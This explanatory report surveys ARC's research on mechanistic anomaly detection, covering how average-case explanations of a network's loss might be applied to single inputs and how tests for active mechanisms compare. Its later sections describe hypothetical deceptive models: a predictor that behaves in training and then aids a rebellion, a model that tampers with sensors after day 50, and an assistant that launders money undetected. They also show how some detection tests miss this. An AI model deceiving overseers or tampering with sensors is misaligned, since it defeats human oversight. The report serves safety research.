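# Applying an average-case explanation of a model's loss to a single input

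## What it means to explain a model's loss, and why apply the explanation to one input

Applying an average-case explanation to a single input is a proposed way to check an AI system's behaviour case by case. Researchers would first study a neural network's internals to work out why it does well on average. For each new input, they would then ask whether the network does well for the same reason. The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on keeping future machine-learning systems in line with human interests. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, set out the idea in late 2022 under the name "mechanistic anomaly detection".

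### Loss and average loss

A neural network, or model, is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training a model requires a loss, a number that scores how badly the model does on one input. If it rains, a forecasting model that gave rain a 90% chance has a small loss for that day, while one that gave it a 10% chance has a large loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss over many inputs.

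That average depends on the input distribution D, which specifies which inputs can occur and how often. If ℓ(x) is the model's loss on an input x, the average loss is E[ℓ(x)], the expected value of ℓ(x) when x is drawn from D. A model can have a low average loss and still have a very high loss on rare inputs. For example, a model with loss 100 on one input in a million and loss 0 on the rest has an average loss of 0.0001.

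### Explaining an average

People usually estimate a model's average loss by sampling inputs from the input distribution D, running the model on them and averaging the losses. This estimate is usually accurate, but it doesn't explain why the average loss has that value. An average-case explanation accounts for the value using only the model's weights and D.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have long disagreed about what counts as a complete explanation of a model. ARC's current answer, given in *AlgZoo*, a post that releases a set of tiny trained networks as test cases, is unusually definite. *AlgZoo* treats explaining a model as giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, which is one deduced from the model's structure rather than inferred from a sample of its outputs.

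ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function that maps strings of n bits to numbers, where a simple argument from the function's structure suggests an average of 0. If the function returns 1 on each of a hundred strings, a sampler would report an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should report 100/2ⁿ, which for n = 20 is about 0.0001. It counts the hundred values it has computed and leaves its estimate for all the other strings at 0, because it has no information about the structure that connects them to the hundred. This answer is badly wrong if the function returns 1 everywhere. ARC holds that a short explanation of that fact must then exist, and that the estimator may answer 1 only once it has the explanation.

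This seemingly perverse way of treating evidence has a safety purpose. Any method that extrapolates from tests would fail on a model that behaves well whenever people test it and differently otherwise.

Covariance propagation is a simple mechanistic method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means and covariances of the values in the first layer. It then approximates those values as multivariate normal to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the average output. It never runs the network on an individual input. Michael Winer's overview for ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), reports that a refinement which tracks further statistics, called cumulants, beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network. That result holds on average over possible settings of the weights. Trained networks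 are harder because they have more structure, and ARC would count it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a trained network of just 432 parameters.

Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether of the whole model or of any component, including a single neuron. He makes an exception for the input distribution, which researchers may learn about from samples, since nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. He treats the two differently because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas (data poisoning aside) nothing has optimised the statistics of the outside world in that way.

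### Grading an explanation

Some mechanistic estimates are nearly worthless. For example, if a model has to pick one of ten numbers, one can deduce an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One test compares squared error with the amount of computation used. The baseline is sampling, whose expected squared error with N random inputs is the variance of the model's output divided by N. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the model that is roughly no longer than the list of weights. ARC calls this the "matching sampling principle". The gain could be enormous when a model has exploitable structure. In an illustration from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in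 a million. Someone who understands the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent can estimate the three probabilities with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of the model's performance remains a coincidence. An outcome that chance would produce once in 2ᵏ tries counts as k bits. The explanation may itself include a check with an unlikely result. For instance, finding that two coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds about 11 bits. The total also includes whatever is still unlikely about the model's actual accuracy, given the estimate and its stated uncertainty. ARC calls a model fully understood when the total is no larger than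 the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. For a network of ten parameters, ARC reached a total of about 40 bits, which it thought plausibly met that standard.

In practice ARC mostly uses squared error against compute, which is easier to work with and closer to its intended applications. Both ways of grading an explanation are about averages, so an explanation could score well on either before anyone has worked out what it implies about a particular input.

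### The diamond in the vault

A thought experiment in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano's 2022 post, shows most clearly why we might care about one particular input. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally but does not reveal in its outputs.) A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and people want to use its predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond.

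The cameras can show a diamond either because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The model correctly predicts the same images in both cases, so its loss is equally low. Anyone who picks plans by the predicted images alone may pick one that involves tampering.

Christiano suggests starting with a clean set, a collection of inputs on which people assume that the model behaves well for acceptable reasons. In the vault, these are situations where the diamond appears on camera and really is there. Something about the model must account for the very specific pattern in its predictions on this set, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different angles agree, and the object stays the same from one moment to the next.

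Once training is over, the weights alone determine what the model computes, so it should be possible to explain the pattern from the weights and the inputs without mentioning training. For a model that contains something like a simulation of physics, this mechanistic explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same. Christiano sets aside what he calls the teleological explanation, that training rewarded the model for matching reality and in reality diamonds stay put. That explanation would not help here anyway, because it applies equally well to a correct prediction of tampered footage.

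Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts a fake in its place between two frames of video. The image stays constant because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way, not because an arrangement of atoms stayed constant. Tampering with the cameras breaks a different step of the explanation, since the cameras no longer record the light the diamond reflects. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica were exact to the last atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because the structure is stable under small disturbances, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave everything looking the same. He even suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define whatever the robber did as not stealing it.

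### From the explanation to a decision

In the safety argument, researchers first explain why the model's loss is low on average, or why some other average over the clean set has the value it has. They then apply the explanation to a new input, which can be called restriction, and reach a verdict on whether it accounts for the model's behaviour on that input fully, partly or not at all. Finally, they act on the verdict. In the vault, they would reject a plan if the diamond might appear safe for abnormal reasons. With a deployed system, they could shut it down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano concedes that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because nobody can supervise the model properly on that input.

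Christiano also states the question in general terms. Let f be a function that runs the model and scores some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On the clean set, f varies around its average, E[f]. The question is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] for a new input x* comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the clean set, and how much comes from something new. A mechanism is a part of the model's computation that an explanation cites as a reason for the behaviour. An input is a mechanistic anomaly if it produces a familiar behaviour through a mechanism that does not explain that behaviour on the clean set. Ordinary anomaly detection searches for unusual inputs, so it can miss a mechanistic anomaly that looks innocuous and flag a strange input that the model handles in its usual way.

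The same reasoning might apply to deceptive alignment, the worry that a model with its own aims could behave well in training because doing so serves those aims. Christiano imagines a video predictor whose real aim is to make paperclips. It predicts accurately during training so that it stays in use, then after deployment gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, so looking for a part that is active only during the betrayal would not help. He hopes the outputs still vary for different reasons. In training they vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas after deployment they vary with its strategy.

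Restricting an explanation to a single input serves a different purpose from using it to estimate the average loss. A mechanistic estimate supplies a number that may take a great deal of compute to find any other way. On a single input, one run of the model gives the output, but the researcher still needs the reason for it. It is not obvious that an explanation good enough to yield the right average will also supply that reason.

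### Three challenges

Another post from late 2022, Christiano's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* for ARC, divides the work into three challenges. The first is to define formally what an explanation is. The second is to find explanations of important behaviours that are specific enough to separate cases such as a real face in front of a camera from a picture of a face. The third is to check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is "because of" a particular explanation. Applying an average-case explanation to one input is the third challenge.

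At the time, Christiano thought that finding explanations carried the main technical risk. He had some intuition for why formalising and checking should be possible, and expected significant progress on both within six months, but he knew of no simple argument that finding explanations should be tractable. He also gave a caricature in which checking is almost trivial. Suppose that one neuron in a model represents its belief that a person is standing in front of the camera, and that this neuron explains why the model predicts images of faces. Checking a new input then only requires looking at whether the neuron is on. Christiano did not expect real networks to be so simple, though he thought checking would work in much the same way for more complicated representations.

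### Where the idea stands

Checking instances took up about a third of ARC's research in late 2022. In a later overview, ARC still called mechanistic anomaly detection the most promising approach it knew for distinguishing mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi describes it as one of two tasks ARC had chosen to make the goal of explanation concrete. The other was estimating the probability of very rare outputs. During 2025, ARC turned to the narrower goal of outperforming random sampling, which it considered more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications.

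By mid-2026 the idea had become a much lower priority for ARC. In his overview of ARC's plan, Winer lists five ingredients and marks only anomaly detection as optional, though he stresses that he does not speak for the whole organisation. He reports that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on understanding why models get low loss. He adds that many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture. Christiano's forecast of quick progress on checking has not come true. Winer's overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog on 28 September 2026.

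Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director, after serving as technical lead at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how a given model will behave in new conditions, and use those predictions to define a better loss. He says this plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations for neural networks is tractable, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

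Christiano mentions checking individual instances in a footnote rather than as one of the two bets. He still believes that explanations will help to define losses in terms of what causes a regularity, and he cites an older post for the intuition. He adds that ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

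## What different kinds of explanation say about one input

Two explanations can give the same correct average loss for a model but differ in what they imply about a particular input. One may divide the inputs into situations and show why the model does well in each. To apply it to a new input, we only have to find which situation the input belongs to. Another may use only statistics of the whole input distribution, so it has no situations to match the new input to.

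### Explanation by cases

*AlgZoo* contains a good example of an explanation that carries over to single inputs. It explains a ten-parameter network that ARC calls M(2,2). The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to report the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It is a recurrent network with two neurons, whose values it keeps in memory and updates with the same weights each time it reads a number. Each value passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

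The network scores each position and picks the one with the higher score, so its answer depends only on the sign of Δ, the second score minus the first. Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

As long as the same neurons stay on, Δ is a linear function of the inputs. ARC shows that the plane of possible inputs splits into six wedges that meet at the origin, and that in each wedge Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge.

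The wedges correspond to which neurons are on after each of the two steps. ARC gives the weight ranges and a diagram of the wedges, but the algebra here is this report's own. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, each new number enters one neuron with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. When x₀ is positive, only the first neuron is on after the first step, and it holds x₀. At the second step, the first neuron receives x₁ − αx₀ and the second receives βx₀ − x₁, where α is at most 1 and β is at least 1. Only the second neuron is on if x₁ is below αx₀, only the first is on if x₁ is above βx₀, and both are on in between. A negative x₀ gives three more wedges in the same way.

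Four of the six wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is always correct in those four. For instance, when x₀ is positive and x₁ is below αx₀, Δ is a positive multiple of βx₀ − x₁, which is positive because βx₀ ≥ x₀ > x₁.

The other two wedges lie on both sides of the line x₀ = x₁. The network would be right everywhere in them only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, which would make Δ proportional to x₀ − x₁. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The boundary where the network changes its answer is therefore at a tiny angle to the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong on the inputs between them.

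ARC draws the two numbers from independent standard normal distributions, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. Near the diagonal, changing a line's slope by one part in 2¹¹ turns it by half that amount in radians. The old and new lines enclose a sliver of that angle on each side of the origin. The network fails on inputs in these two slivers, which make up 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the full circle, so its error rate is about 1 in 13,000. ARC measured a very similar rate.

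We can also use the same account to work out whether the network gets a particular input right, and why. Suppose a₀ is larger than a₁ by one part in 2¹¹, or a factor of about 1.0005. On the input (1, −1), the network is right, and only its second neuron is on at the end. On (1, 1.0002), Δ should be negative because x₁ is larger, but it is a₁ × (1.0005 − 1.0002), which is positive, so the network gets this input wrong.

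Even here, determining whether the model fails on one input takes slightly more information than determining its error rate, because it requires the sign of the gap between a₀ and a₁ as well as its size. If a₀ were smaller than a₁ by the same amount, the error rate would be the same, but the failures would all be on the other side of the line. This hardly matters for M(2,2), since anyone can compute both coefficients exactly.

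Explanation by cases doesn't scale. ARC's total of about 40 bits of surprise for M(2,2) consists of 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four easy wedges, and about 22 for the near-equalities in the other two. The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so for much deeper networks, checking every region would involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain and take more computation than sampling.

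M(4,3) is a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC considered pure brute force inadequate even for this small model, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of separate checks. The resulting accuracy estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands the model, though it is less sure of this than it is for M(2,2).

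M(16,10) has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for features in this model, meaning recognisable quantities that the neurons compute. Two neurons together track the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). One holds roughly the maximum before the latest number, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. After the sequence 1, 3, 2, the first holds about 3 and the second about 0, because the 2 did not raise the maximum. Three more neurons compute related maxima, some of which leave out one of the earlier numbers.

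This describes in some detail what happens on a single input, but it doesn't explain the average. It covers five neurons, and most of the other eleven have denser connections that ARC has not untangled. ARC's descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it has no adequate mechanistic estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy. If M(16,10) got a particular sequence right, we could describe what some of its neurons did, but we couldn't compare that with the full reason it usually succeeds, because nobody knows it.

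### Explanation by moments

Cumulant propagation, a refinement of covariance propagation that is more efficient than sampling, has the opposite strengths. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution, closely related to its moments (averages of powers and products). First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The covariance of two quantities X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is positive if they tend to be high together and low together. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero.

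Like covariance propagation, the method carries these statistics from one layer to the next. Each layer's weights turn its inputs into weighted sums, whose cumulants can be computed exactly from those of the inputs. Each sum then passes through an activation function such as ReLU. The method writes this function as a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to a Gaussian, and uses the leading terms to approximate the cumulants after the activation.

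For example, suppose a network takes independent standard normal inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the ReLU of each averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, and the average output is about 1.13. The network outputs 2 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the input (−1, 0), but we calculated the average without evaluating the network on either input.

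In the right setting, the method estimates averages very accurately. If a network has n neurons in each layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. It beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of over 100. It also estimated well how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples take, its relative error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695.

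These results depend on random weights and sufficient width. At eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Training can also produce weights for which the low-order cumulants are not the largest, so ARC does not expect the method to work even on a two-layer network if the second layer's weights can be arbitrary. Applying the explanation to one input would still be a problem if the estimate of the average were perfect.

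Consider a model whose output is a product, f = g·h, where g and h both have mean 0 and their covariance is 0.5. (This example and the argument around it are this report's own.) The average of f is then E[g]E[h] + Cov(g, h) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance fully accounts for this average, in the sense that cumulant propagation would get the right answer because of it. But if f is high on a particular input, is that because of the covariance?

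It's hard to see what the covariance could mean for a single input. With the means of g and h both at zero, their covariance is the average of g(x)h(x) over all inputs x, so no single input has a covariance. The natural measure of how much x contributes to the covariance is g(x)h(x), which is just f(x) again.

We could instead rerun the explanation on a distribution that contains only x. Every variance and covariance is then zero, and the means are g(x) and h(x). The formula still gives the right answer, g(x)h(x) + 0, but the whole output now comes from the product of the means, which contributed nothing to the original average. In a full network, cumulant propagation on a single input reduces to an ordinary run of the model.

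A different explanation of the same average might do better. Suppose the input has three parts: two signs, s and t, each +1 or −1, and a switch that is on or off. All eight combinations are equally likely. Let g = s, and let h = s when the switch is on and h = t when it is off.

| Switch | Signs s and t | f = g·h | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Any | 1 | 4 |
| Off | Same | 1 | 2 |
| Off | Opposite | −1 | 2 |

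The means are 0 and the covariance is 4/8 = 0.5, as before, but we can now also explain the average by cases. When the switch is on, h copies g, and when it is off, the two are unrelated. This explanation gives the same average, and it also separates the four inputs where f is 1 because h copies g from the two where the signs agree by chance. The covariance alone can't separate them, because many other ways of computing g and h would also give 0.5.

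We can still use a layer's moments, such as its means and covariances, to check how unusual a single input's internal values are. But this check can miss the difference that matters. If s and t are both 1, then g and h are both 1 whether the switch is on or off, so no measure of how typical g and h are can distinguish the two cases.

### Explanation by presumed independence

Both ways of explaining a network usually leave gaps, and ARC's standard way of filling them is to presume independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes this rule. If you know nothing about how X and Y are related, you estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and you keep that estimate until someone points out a connection. The rule can produce good estimates of quantities that nobody can calculate exactly, but often without explaining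 any of the individual terms.

Winer's overview for ARC gives an example from number theory, which is to find the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over all the numbers up to 2³⁰. λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

We have no reason to expect more of one sign than the other, so we can presume that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. This gives an estimate of 0 for the average. If we then find that λ(991332184) is −1, the estimate should move by only about a billionth, as in ARC's earlier example with strings of n bits. Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half the time. The lack of correlation is still unproven, though Winer notes that it would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis, which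 is also unproven.

This argument explains well why the average is close to zero, but it doesn't explain why λ(12) is −1. That depends on the factors of 12, which the argument doesn't use. For any single number, the presumption gives an estimate of 0, a value λ never takes. The estimate is off by exactly 1 on each of the billion or so terms, but these errors don't make the explanation of the average any worse.

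*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example of the same kind, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the guess for the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5 and leaves the other nineteen guesses unchanged. After twenty such proofs, the estimate reaches the true sum, 78. The original guess of 90 was reasonable, but it gave every term the same value, 4.5, which no digit can equal.

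Arguments that *overturn* a presumption of independence can be different in this respect. Among numbers up to N, roughly one in ln N is prime. If we presumed that x and x + 1 are prime independently, we would expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes up to N, and infinitely many in total. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. That reason applies to each pair separately: 14 and 15 can't both be prime because 14 is even. When an explanation of a network combines definite structure with a presumption that everything else is unrelated, we should expect only the structural part to carry over to a single input.

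### How errors cancel

An explanation can get a model's average loss right without being nearly right about most inputs. Suppose a model has loss 0 on nine inputs and loss 1 on a tenth, and an explanation predicts a loss of 0.1 on each. The predicted average of 0.1 is correct, even though every individual prediction is wrong, because the nine overestimates of 0.1 cancel the one underestimate of 0.9.

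The explanation gets a perfect score if we grade it by the squared error of its estimate of the average, as ARC usually does. But its average squared error on individual inputs is 0.09, the full variance of the loss, so it accounts for none of the differences between inputs. Its error is largest on the input we would most like to know about.

Even an explanation that distinguishes between inputs can be wrong about individual ones. It could predict a loss of 1 on the third input and 0 on the rest, when the model actually fails on the seventh. The predicted average would still be exactly 0.1, but the predictions for both inputs would be wrong. Similarly, an account of M(2,2) that got the sign of the coefficient gap wrong would predict the correct error rate but misidentify the inputs on which the model fails.

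An estimate can become more accurate on individual terms while becoming less accurate on their sum. Christiano and colleagues consider three unknown numbers A, B and C, each +1 or −1. The default estimate is 0 for each number, and so 0 for their sum. Suppose someone proves that A is 1, which raises the estimate of the sum to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. The proof removed the error on A and left the errors on B and C unchanged, but it doubled the error on the sum from 1 to 2. They use this to show that valid arguments sometimes make estimates worse. It also means we can't judge how accurate an explanation is on individual terms from its estimate of the total.

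### Linearity and its two uninformative extremes

The heuristic estimator from ARC's more formal work provides a general way to state the difficulty. It is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns G(Y | Π), a best guess at the value of Y given those arguments. An explanation of a model would be one such set of arguments.

Christiano and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to use G on a single input. The first step is to find arguments Π that explain the low average loss, so that G(E[ℓ] | Π) is low. The next is to take a new input x* on which the loss is also low and compute G(ℓ(x*) | Π), the estimate of the loss on x* using only those arguments. If the estimate is low, the reasons that explain the average also explain this case. If it is high, the model must have done well on x* for some other reason, and x* is a mechanistic anomaly.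 One of their examples is a financial assistant that normally gets a low loss by making good decisions, but gets a low loss on one input by laundering money in a way the loss does not detect.

Both papers also say that a good estimator should be linear, meaning that its estimate of aX + bY should equal a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y. The 2022 paper lists linearity as one of six desirable properties and reports that no known estimator has all six. For simple logical circuits, one algorithm is linear and also respects proofs, meaning that any proof that Y is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from falling below 0. But uninformative arguments also change its estimates.

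Linearity has an immediate consequence for restriction. If there are N equally likely inputs, the average loss is the sum of the individual losses divided by N. So the estimate of the average must equal the average of the estimates:

G(E[ℓ] | Π) = (1/N) × [G(ℓ(x₁) | Π) + … + G(ℓ(x_N) | Π)]

In a closely related footnote, the 2022 paper notes that estimating a circuit's output on an unknown random input is essentially equivalent to estimating its average output over all inputs, because of linearity. The rest of the argument in this section is this report's own.

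Suppose first that the explanation doesn't distinguish between inputs, as with the moments and the presumption of independence above. Then every term on the right is the same and equals the estimated average. If that average is low, the estimate for every input is low, so the test can never flag anything. The estimate will be wrong for an input whose loss is actually high, but we could find that loss by running the model once. Linearity doesn't directly cover a new input from outside the original distribution, but such an input will get the same low estimate if the explanation can't distinguish it from the others.

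At the other extreme, suppose we give G the full computation of the model and its loss on x*. That computation proves that the loss is some number c. Respect for proofs then requires the estimates of ℓ(x*) − c and c − ℓ(x*) to both be at least 0, so an estimator that is linear and gets constants right must return c. If the loss on x* is low, the estimate is low too, whatever mechanism produced the low loss, so the money-laundering case passes as easily as an honest one.

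Both extremes satisfy linearity, but neither can give a useful verdict. In the example with ten inputs, one extreme estimates 0.1 for every input, and the other estimates 0 for nine inputs and 1 for the remaining one. Restriction needs an estimate between these extremes, one that uses some facts about x* but not enough to determine the answer.

The 2024 paper combines an explanation with a record of the model's computation on x* in two other applications. In one, G uses the record of a fast model's run to predict what a slower, more trusted model would output. In the other, G uses the record of a model's run to predict whether a separate catastrophe detector would be triggered. The second extreme doesn't arise in either case, because the record covers one computation and the estimate concerns another. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the quantity being estimated is usually the model's own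 loss, so the full record and the calculation of the loss together determine it.

Some conditions on an estimate are stricter than a correct average but don't require the exact answer for every input. The 2024 paper studies a family of these conditions for a different purpose, to define a reasonable estimator. An estimate is "accurate" with respect to some quantity X if its errors, weighted by X, average to zero. If X is always 1, only the average has to be right. If X is 1 for some group of inputs and 0 for the rest, the errors must cancel within that group. Smaller groups make the condition stricter, and when each input has its own group, every estimate must be exactly right. The paper found serious obstacles to using accuracy as a general standard. Computing a perfectly accurate linear estimate is intractable even in a simple setting, and the choice of distribution seems arbitrary.

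Choosing something in between also raises a problem that linearity can't solve. In the model with the switch, if G is given only whether the switch is on, its estimate of f should be 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, which gives the correct average of 0.5. If G is instead given only whether s and t have the same sign, its estimate should be 1 when they do, because f is then certain to be 1, and 0 when they don't, because f is then equally likely to be 1 or −1. These estimates also average to 0.5.

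The two versions disagree about particular inputs. When the switch is on and the signs differ, the output is 1. The first version predicts this, so it counts as explaining the output, while the second predicts 0 and does not. When the switch is off and the signs agree, only the second version counts as explaining the output. The first version seems better because the switch controls whether h copies g. But both fit the average perfectly, so we can only judge between them by looking at how the model computes its output on the input in question.

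## Tests for whether a mechanism is active on an input

To find out whether a model succeeds on an input for its usual reasons, we need to know which mechanisms are active on that input. Researchers have suggested checking whether the explanation's premises hold, predicting the model's success from the features the explanation cites, removing parts of the computation to see whether the output changes, and looking for unusual internal values. These tests can give different results on the same input, and the results of some also depend on which of several equally accurate explanations we start from.

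### A model that behaves until day 50

In an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Daniel Filan described a model that plans to behave well at first and take over on day 50. Xu recast this as a model that checks the date every day, does its job before day 50, and turns against people from then on. If training runs up to day 40 and deployment up to day 60, the model behaves perfectly throughout training.

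To compare the tests, we can fill in some details. (These details, and the calculations that use them, are this report's own.) Suppose the model computes three internal values, each 0 or 1:

- c is 1 if the day is before 50.
- h is 1 if the model's honest plan for the day would succeed.
- t is 1 if its plan for tampering with the sensors would fool them.

The model follows the honest plan when c is 1 and the tampering plan when c is 0. Its measured reward is 1 if the sensors show success and 0 otherwise. This gives R = c·h + (1 − c)·t, where h and t are the measured rewards under the honest and tampering plans.

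The clean set contains many inputs from days 1 to 40. On these, c is always 1, h is 1 on 90% of inputs, and t is 1 on 50%, independently of h. The average reward is therefore 0.9. On day 55, h and t are both 1 but c is 0, so the model tampers with the sensors and gets a reward of 1. The honest plan would have earned the same reward.

### Checking the explanation's premises

Xu's own test starts from what an explanation has to assume. Anyone who studies this model will notice that it would harm people if the daily check failed, and will want to know why it never does so in training. The explanation therefore has to assume that the check always passes, which is true on the clean set.

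The test checks the explanation's premises against the model's internal values on a new input and reports any that fail. On day 55, c is 0, so the premise about c fails and the test flags the input. The test doesn't require knowing what the model does when a premise fails, so it could catch tampering that no one had thought of.

For the same reason, the test can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. Xu worries that it would flag too much. For example, if every date in training was before 2023, an input dated 2024 would break a premise even if the model handled it in the usual way.

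He is less worried when new inputs come from the same distribution as the clean set. With a million clean inputs, he expects about one false alarm per million new ones. For a single premise, suppose N clean inputs and one new input are drawn independently from the same distribution. A false alarm requires the new input to be the only one of the N + 1 that breaks the premise. Each input is equally likely to be that one, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/(N + 1).

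But an explanation of a large network may have many premises, and any of them could fail. With K premises and N clean inputs, the bound on the false alarm rate rises to K/(N + 1), so ten thousand premises and a million clean inputs could produce false alarms on up to 1% of new inputs. If researchers choose their premises by checking which conditions held on the clean set, K must count every condition they considered.

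The test also needs premises that a single input can violate, so it can't use statements about a covariance. The result also depends on how broadly the premises describe the model. Filan objected that, described at a high enough level, a model that is always waiting for its chance to take over reasons the same way before and after day 50. If the explanation's only premise were "the model does whatever best serves its takeover plan", the test would flag nothing on day 55.

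### Predicting from the explanation's features

In *Heuristic Arguments* (2023), Neyman, another ARC researcher, proposes a test based on prediction. He starts with a model that does exactly what people want on a clean set of inputs, and a new input on which it also gets a high reward. Researchers first look for a formal mechanistic explanation of the high reward on the clean set. This explanation cites features of the model's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input), such as the product of three activations.

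The test then predicts the reward on the new input using only those features. If they aren't enough to explain the high reward, the test flags the input.

This resembles the test that Christiano and colleagues built on the estimator G. In Neyman's version, the estimator receives only the new input's values for the features in the explanation. This avoids both uninformative extremes, as long as the features vary between inputs without fully determining the reward.

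On day 55, the test's result depends on whether the explanation includes c. Suppose it includes c and h, and explains the reward by the fact that R equals h whenever c is 1. That day c is 0, so the reward depends on t, which the explanation leaves out. The best prediction from c and h is t's average, 0.5. The actual reward is 1, so c and h don't fully predict it, and the test flags the input.

Suppose the explanation includes only h, which predicts the reward perfectly on the clean set because c never changes there. On day 55, h is 1, so the prediction is also 1 and the tampering goes undetected.

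Anyone who chose features by fitting a statistical model to the clean set could make this mistake, because a value that never varies can't improve the fit. A mechanistic explanation should avoid it, because it has to derive the reward from the weights, and no valid derivation gets from h to R without using the fact that c is 1.

In a real network, the features would probably predict the reward imperfectly even on the clean set, so someone would have to decide how large a shortfall to attribute to chance.

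### Replacing whatever a hypothesis calls irrelevant

We can test whether a mechanism is active on an input by removing it. If the mechanism contributes to the output, the output should usually change. Researchers often remove part of a network by setting its activations to zero or to their average.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, rather than with zero. It argues that when researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour, and rarely that the model would work just as well without it. Zero might be a value that the part never takes, so using it could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. An activation from a random other input is a typical value that doesn't depend on the current input.

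A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a map from the nodes of the simpler graph to those of the model. In Redwood's example, the model takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D is on if either check passes. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another node, C, are irrelevant.

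If this is right, we can run the model on (5, 6, 7) but replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. We can also replace C's activation with one from any input.

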